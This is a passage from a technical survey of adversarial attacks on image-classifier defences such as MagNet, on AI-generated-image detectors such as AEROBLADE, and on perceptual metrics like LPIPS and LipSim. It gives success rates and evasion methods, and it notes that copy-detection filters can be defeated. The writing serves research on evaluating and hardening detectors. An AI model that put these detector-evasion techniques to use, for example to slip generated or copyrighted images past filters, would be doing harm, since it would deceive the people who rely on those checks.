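MagNet did very well against attackers who didn't know about it. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it handled more than 99 per cent of images correctly for nine of ten attacks, and 92 per cent for the tenth. An image counted as correct if MagNet rejected it or the classifier identified it properly. The MNIST results used reconstruction error without the companion test, with each detector set to reject at most 0.1 per cent of clean validation images. On CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the full defence scored between 76 and 100 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6 to 86.8 per cent.

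Accuracy fell to 0 when the attacker knew which autoencoder MagNet would use. Meng and Chen therefore trained eight autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random, which raised accuracy to about 80 per cent. An attack aimed at one autoencoder always worked when MagNet picked that one, but accuracy was about 92 per cent when it picked any of the other seven, so the expected accuracy was seven-eighths of 92, or 80.5 per cent. Meng and Chen removed the detectors for both tests, which used CIFAR-10, because the attack program could not handle several networks that make separate decisions. The tests therefore don't show whether the reconstruction error would have revealed the attack.

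Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet with its detectors in place. Their attacker knew the design but not the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and looked for images that would get past all of them. They then tried those images on the defender's 16 autoencoders:

| Images | Success without MagNet | Average l2 change | Success against MagNet | Average l2 change |
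|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.64 | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.45 |

To evade MagNet, the attack needed changes 37 per cent larger on MNIST and 50 per cent larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes were still tiny, at about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value (an L2 distance of 0.45 over 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1). The MNIST changes averaged about 20 levels and would be easier to see, but the attack already needed about 15 without MagNet.

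The same paper tested APE-GAN, a network trained to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. The adversarial images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and APE-GAN's outputs were 5.8 from the originals. So a network trained to move images towards the clean data can move them further from it when an attacker has chosen the input.

### A survey of ten detectors

In a wider survey, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors from seven papers. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. The table gives the average l2 change needed to fool the classifier, with and without four of the detectors:

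| How the detector works | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Examines the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Compares an image's features with those of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether its answer changes | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

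Carlini and Wagner judged that people would begin to notice the changes in the last two rows. On CIFAR-10, the random method required a change about five times as large, but they still considered it invisible. The feature comparison failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker unaware of it, scoring the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80 per cent of cases.

One experiment bears directly on reconstruction error. It used principal component analysis, the linear method described earlier, to replace each image with its copy before classifying it. The classifier was no harder to fool than one that worked from the original images. Carlini and Wagner also produced adversarial images by changing only the components that the copy retains. In the earlier notation, where V holds the retained directions, such a change has the form Vc. It changes the copy exactly as much as the image,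 so

R(x + Vc) = ‖x + Vc − VVᵀx − Vc‖₂ = ‖x − VVᵀx‖₂ = R(x)

The attack changes the classifier's prediction without changing the reconstruction error. This algebra applies only to linear autoencoders, but the MagNet results show that attackers can also keep the error low for non-linear ones.

Another detector seemed to work on MNIST because the border pixels of its digits are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brightened them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and on CIFAR-10 the method found no difference between original and attacked images. As with the JPEG files in the DIRE experiment, the detector separated the two groups of images for a reason unrelated to realism. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing detectors on more than MNIST and against attackers who know the detector, and reporting the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate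 of 1 per cent.

### Raising the error of generated images

An attacker has to keep the reconstruction error low to evade MagNet but raise it to evade AEROBLADE, which flags images with low errors. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested attacks on AEROBLADE, which Ricker and Fischer helped create, in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They altered 300 images from three generators and compared them with 100 real photographs.

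One attack changes the autoencoder's encoding of the image, and the other increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. At a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC fell to 0.5 or lower for AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD. Below 0.5, a detector tends to rate generated images as more authentic than real photographs.

The attacks usually survived JPEG compression and blur, and images altered to work against one autoencoder often worked against others. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly how the detector measures distance. When Demchenko and colleagues raised the mean squared error instead of LPIPS, the attack was considerably weaker but still worked against AEROBLADE. They acknowledge that they used few images and that the attacks may be less effective for generators whose autoencoders are not public.

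### Disagreement between SSIM and LPIPS

Demchenko and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from their originals. The following values are for Midjourney images at a budget of 3/255, where both attacks reduced the AUROC to slightly below 0.5:

| What the attack changes | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| The image's code | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
| The LPIPS distance between the image and its copy | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |

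The two attacks are equally close to the originals by SSIM, but the second makes a change more than 1.5 times as large by LPIPS. The paper calls the first attack "reasonably imperceptible" and the second more apparent, which agrees with the LPIPS scores. However, its abstract describes the adversarial images as imperceptible without distinguishing between the two attacks. The paper reports no test with viewers.

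LPIPS may overstate how visible the changes are here. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study rarely noticed noise of up to 4 levels per pixel, so most people would probably miss a change of 3 levels at a glance, although they might notice it with a larger picture and more time. The second attack also works by disturbing LPIPS features, so it could easily increase the LPIPS distance from the original more than it increases visibility.

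An LPIPS value also doesn't determine the SSIM. In *RAID*, images perturbed with a budget of 16/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.24, the same as for the attack on the image's code, but their average SSIM was only 0.63.

*Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way of altering personal photographs to prevent people from turning them into fake videos. Of the six methods it compares, its own had the lowest SSIM, 0.80, but the third-best LPIPS distance, 0.200. The paper attributes the low SSIM to its method's subtle colour changes, which it says SSIM and other pixel-based scores penalise more than people would. Another method, MIST, had a slightly better SSIM, 0.82, but the worst LPIPS distance, 0.271.

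Researchers who report only one of these scores could choose the one that favours their method. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because they can give conflicting results and because attackers can optimise against any of them. Reporting several makes selective reporting harder, but it cannot show which measure best matches what people see.

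### Small changes that mislead LPIPS

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu used image sets from Zhang and colleagues, each containing an original photograph and two distorted versions. They kept the 12,227 sets in which all five people had chosen the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version slightly to try to make each measure rank the other version as closer.

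The table shows how often each attack succeeded in cases where the measure originally agreed with people. FGSM computes its noise in one step, while PGD refines it over many. The attack in the last column changes a single pixel.

| Measure | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 77% | 88% | 66% |
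| DISTS, a newer neural measure | 27% | 21% | 67% |

On ordinary distortions, LPIPS agrees with people more often than the l2 distance does, but all three attacks reversed its rankings more often than those of the l2 distance. The successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet changed the images by a root-mean-square of only 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The one-pixel results are less convincing evidence about invisible changes because a bright dot in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels could be obvious, although Ghildyal and Liu considered a single altered pixel suitably imperceptible.

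Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, showed that small changes can also produce large LPIPS distances. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, which moved nearly all the photographs in their test set to an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the original. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, however, the 0.05 limit is about 13 brightness levels, and Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers often noticed noise of up to 8 levels, so some of the changes may have been visible. They also treat an LPIPS distance of 0.5 as the point where people see a difference, but this threshold comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose version of LPIPS uses a different scale.

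### More robust measures

The paper's proposed replacement is also called R-LPIPS. It keeps the AlexNet network and retrains the channel weights on images altered to mislead the measure. For distortions produced by neural networks, this raised agreement with people under one attack from 70.0 to 75.2 per cent. Agreement without an attack barely changed. For traditional distortions such as noise and blur, agreement without an attack fell from 74.6 to 70.9 per cent. R-LPIPS has no mathematical guarantee of robustness, so a stronger attack could still defeat it.

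Making a measure less sensitive to small changes can also make it too lenient. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues took a classifier trained to resist attacks limited by LPIPS and attacked it using R-LPIPS as the limit instead. With the limit set at 0.5 in both cases, the classifier's accuracy under the stronger of two attacks fell from 9.8 per cent with LPIPS to 0.2 per cent with R-LPIPS. This may be because R-LPIPS gives many changes a smaller distance than LPIPS does, so the same limit allows larger changes. The researchers instead present the result as evidence that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks.

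Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, designed a measure with a guarantee. If d is the LipSim distance and an attacker adds a change δ to image x, then for any other image y

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The distance therefore cannot move by more than the l2 size of the change. LipSim achieves this by limiting how much each layer of its network can magnify a difference. The researchers trained it to imitate DreamSim, a more accurate measure that combines three large networks. The table shows how often each agreed with people when an attacker altered the original image:

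| Largest l2 change | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

LipSim's agreement with people is more than ten percentage points lower on unaltered images but falls much less under attack. These figures come from one strong attack, and the share of LipSim's choices that can be guaranteed is lower. A version that agreed with people 82.9 per cent of the time without an attack had a guaranteed score of 66.4 per cent for changes with an l2 size of up to 0.14, and 23.5 per cent for changes of up to 0.42. For comparison, changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one brightness level has an l2 size of 1.5.

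The guarantee can help an attacker. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers four pixels and differs from the road by 0.1 in each of the three colour channels. Deleting the pedestrian changes the frame by √12 × 0.1, or about 0.35, in L2 norm. The LipSim distance from the clean frame can therefore be at most 0.35 on a scale that runs to 2, even if the pedestrian is the only thing in the frame that matters.

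A later paper suggests that measures can be made robust without losing so much agreement with people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds measures from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, after training it to resist attacks. These measures outperformed both R-LPIPS and LipSim. With further training on human choices, they became competitive with DreamSim while remaining robust.

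### Which errors help an attacker

The attacks on LPIPS by Ghildyal and Liu and in the R-LPIPS paper were designed to make it assign large distances to invisible changes. If LPIPS made this error on SHIFT-O, the attack would be even harder to notice than its distance of 0.001 suggests. SHIFT-O would look subtler than it is only if LPIPS assigned too small a distance to a visible change, and these attacks give no reason to suspect that it did.

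The second error matters more to people who use LPIPS to find copies of an image. Someone could make an invisible change to a copyrighted photograph so that an automatic filter no longer recognises it.

There is less evidence on how easily an attacker could exploit the first error. Demchenko and colleagues found that JPEG compression caused significant visible flaws but low LPIPS distances. People also noticed some of the changes made by Laidlaw and colleagues' LPA attack, which stays within an LPIPS limit, but LPA was designed to fool a classifier, not to exploit LPIPS. A more direct test would search for obvious changes with a low LPIPS distance, then check whether viewers notice them. Many of the channel weights in LPIPS are zero, so such changes may exist.

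An attacker who deletes objects may not need to search for inputs that score well. In the Pong example, removing the ball left an SSIM of about 0.97 without any attempt to optimise the score.

A reconstruction error that is too low or too high can mislead an evaluator, depending on how the evaluator uses the score. A detector like MagNet, or a paper that treats low error as evidence of realism, can wrongly accept an input whose error is too low. AEROBLADE treats low error as a sign that an image was generated, so it can miss a generated image whose error is too high.

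### Held-out models

Evaluators can make a score harder to exploit by computing it with a model that the attacker did not use to create the images, such as the different autoencoder suggested earlier for SHIFT. If SHIFT's frames had unusually low errors only under its own autoencoder, that would suggest that SHIFT had exploited weaknesses specific to that autoencoder.

Attacks that always succeeded against one of Meng and Chen's eight autoencoders usually failed against the other seven, so choosing one at random can make their defence, MagNet, harder to attack. However, Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet without access to any of the defender's autoencoders. Networks trained on similar images tend to have similar weaknesses, so an image that gets past 32 autoencoders will probably get past another one.

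Perceptual measures also share weaknesses. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 altered images that had reversed the rankings of LPIPS with AlexNet, strengthened the alterations and tested the images on other measures. The images reversed 43 per cent of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 26 per cent of those by SSIM and 12 per cent of those by the l2 distance. Changing only the backbone of LPIPS therefore avoided more than half of the reversals, and using SSIM or the l2 distance, which differ more from LPIPS with AlexNet, avoided more.

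A different kind of score may detect side effects of the attack. The full version of RDD also checks how well a diffusion model can remove noise from an image's code. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, this part of the score performed close to chance at small attack budgets but improved as the attack grew stronger, because the attack made the images less like those the model had learned. The improvement was much smaller for the attack that targets LPIPS. An attacker who knew about the extra check could try to evade it, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's several detectors.

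A held-out model remains independent only if researchers don't use it to make choices about the attack. If they try twenty versions of an attack and publish the one with the best held-out score, they have optimised against that score as well. They should settle on the attack before computing the held-out score.

Even then, two autoencoders could agree merely because they share the complexity bias described earlier. If SHIFT's frames had low errors on both, evaluators would still need to compare them with clean frames of similar complexity before treating those errors as evidence of realism.
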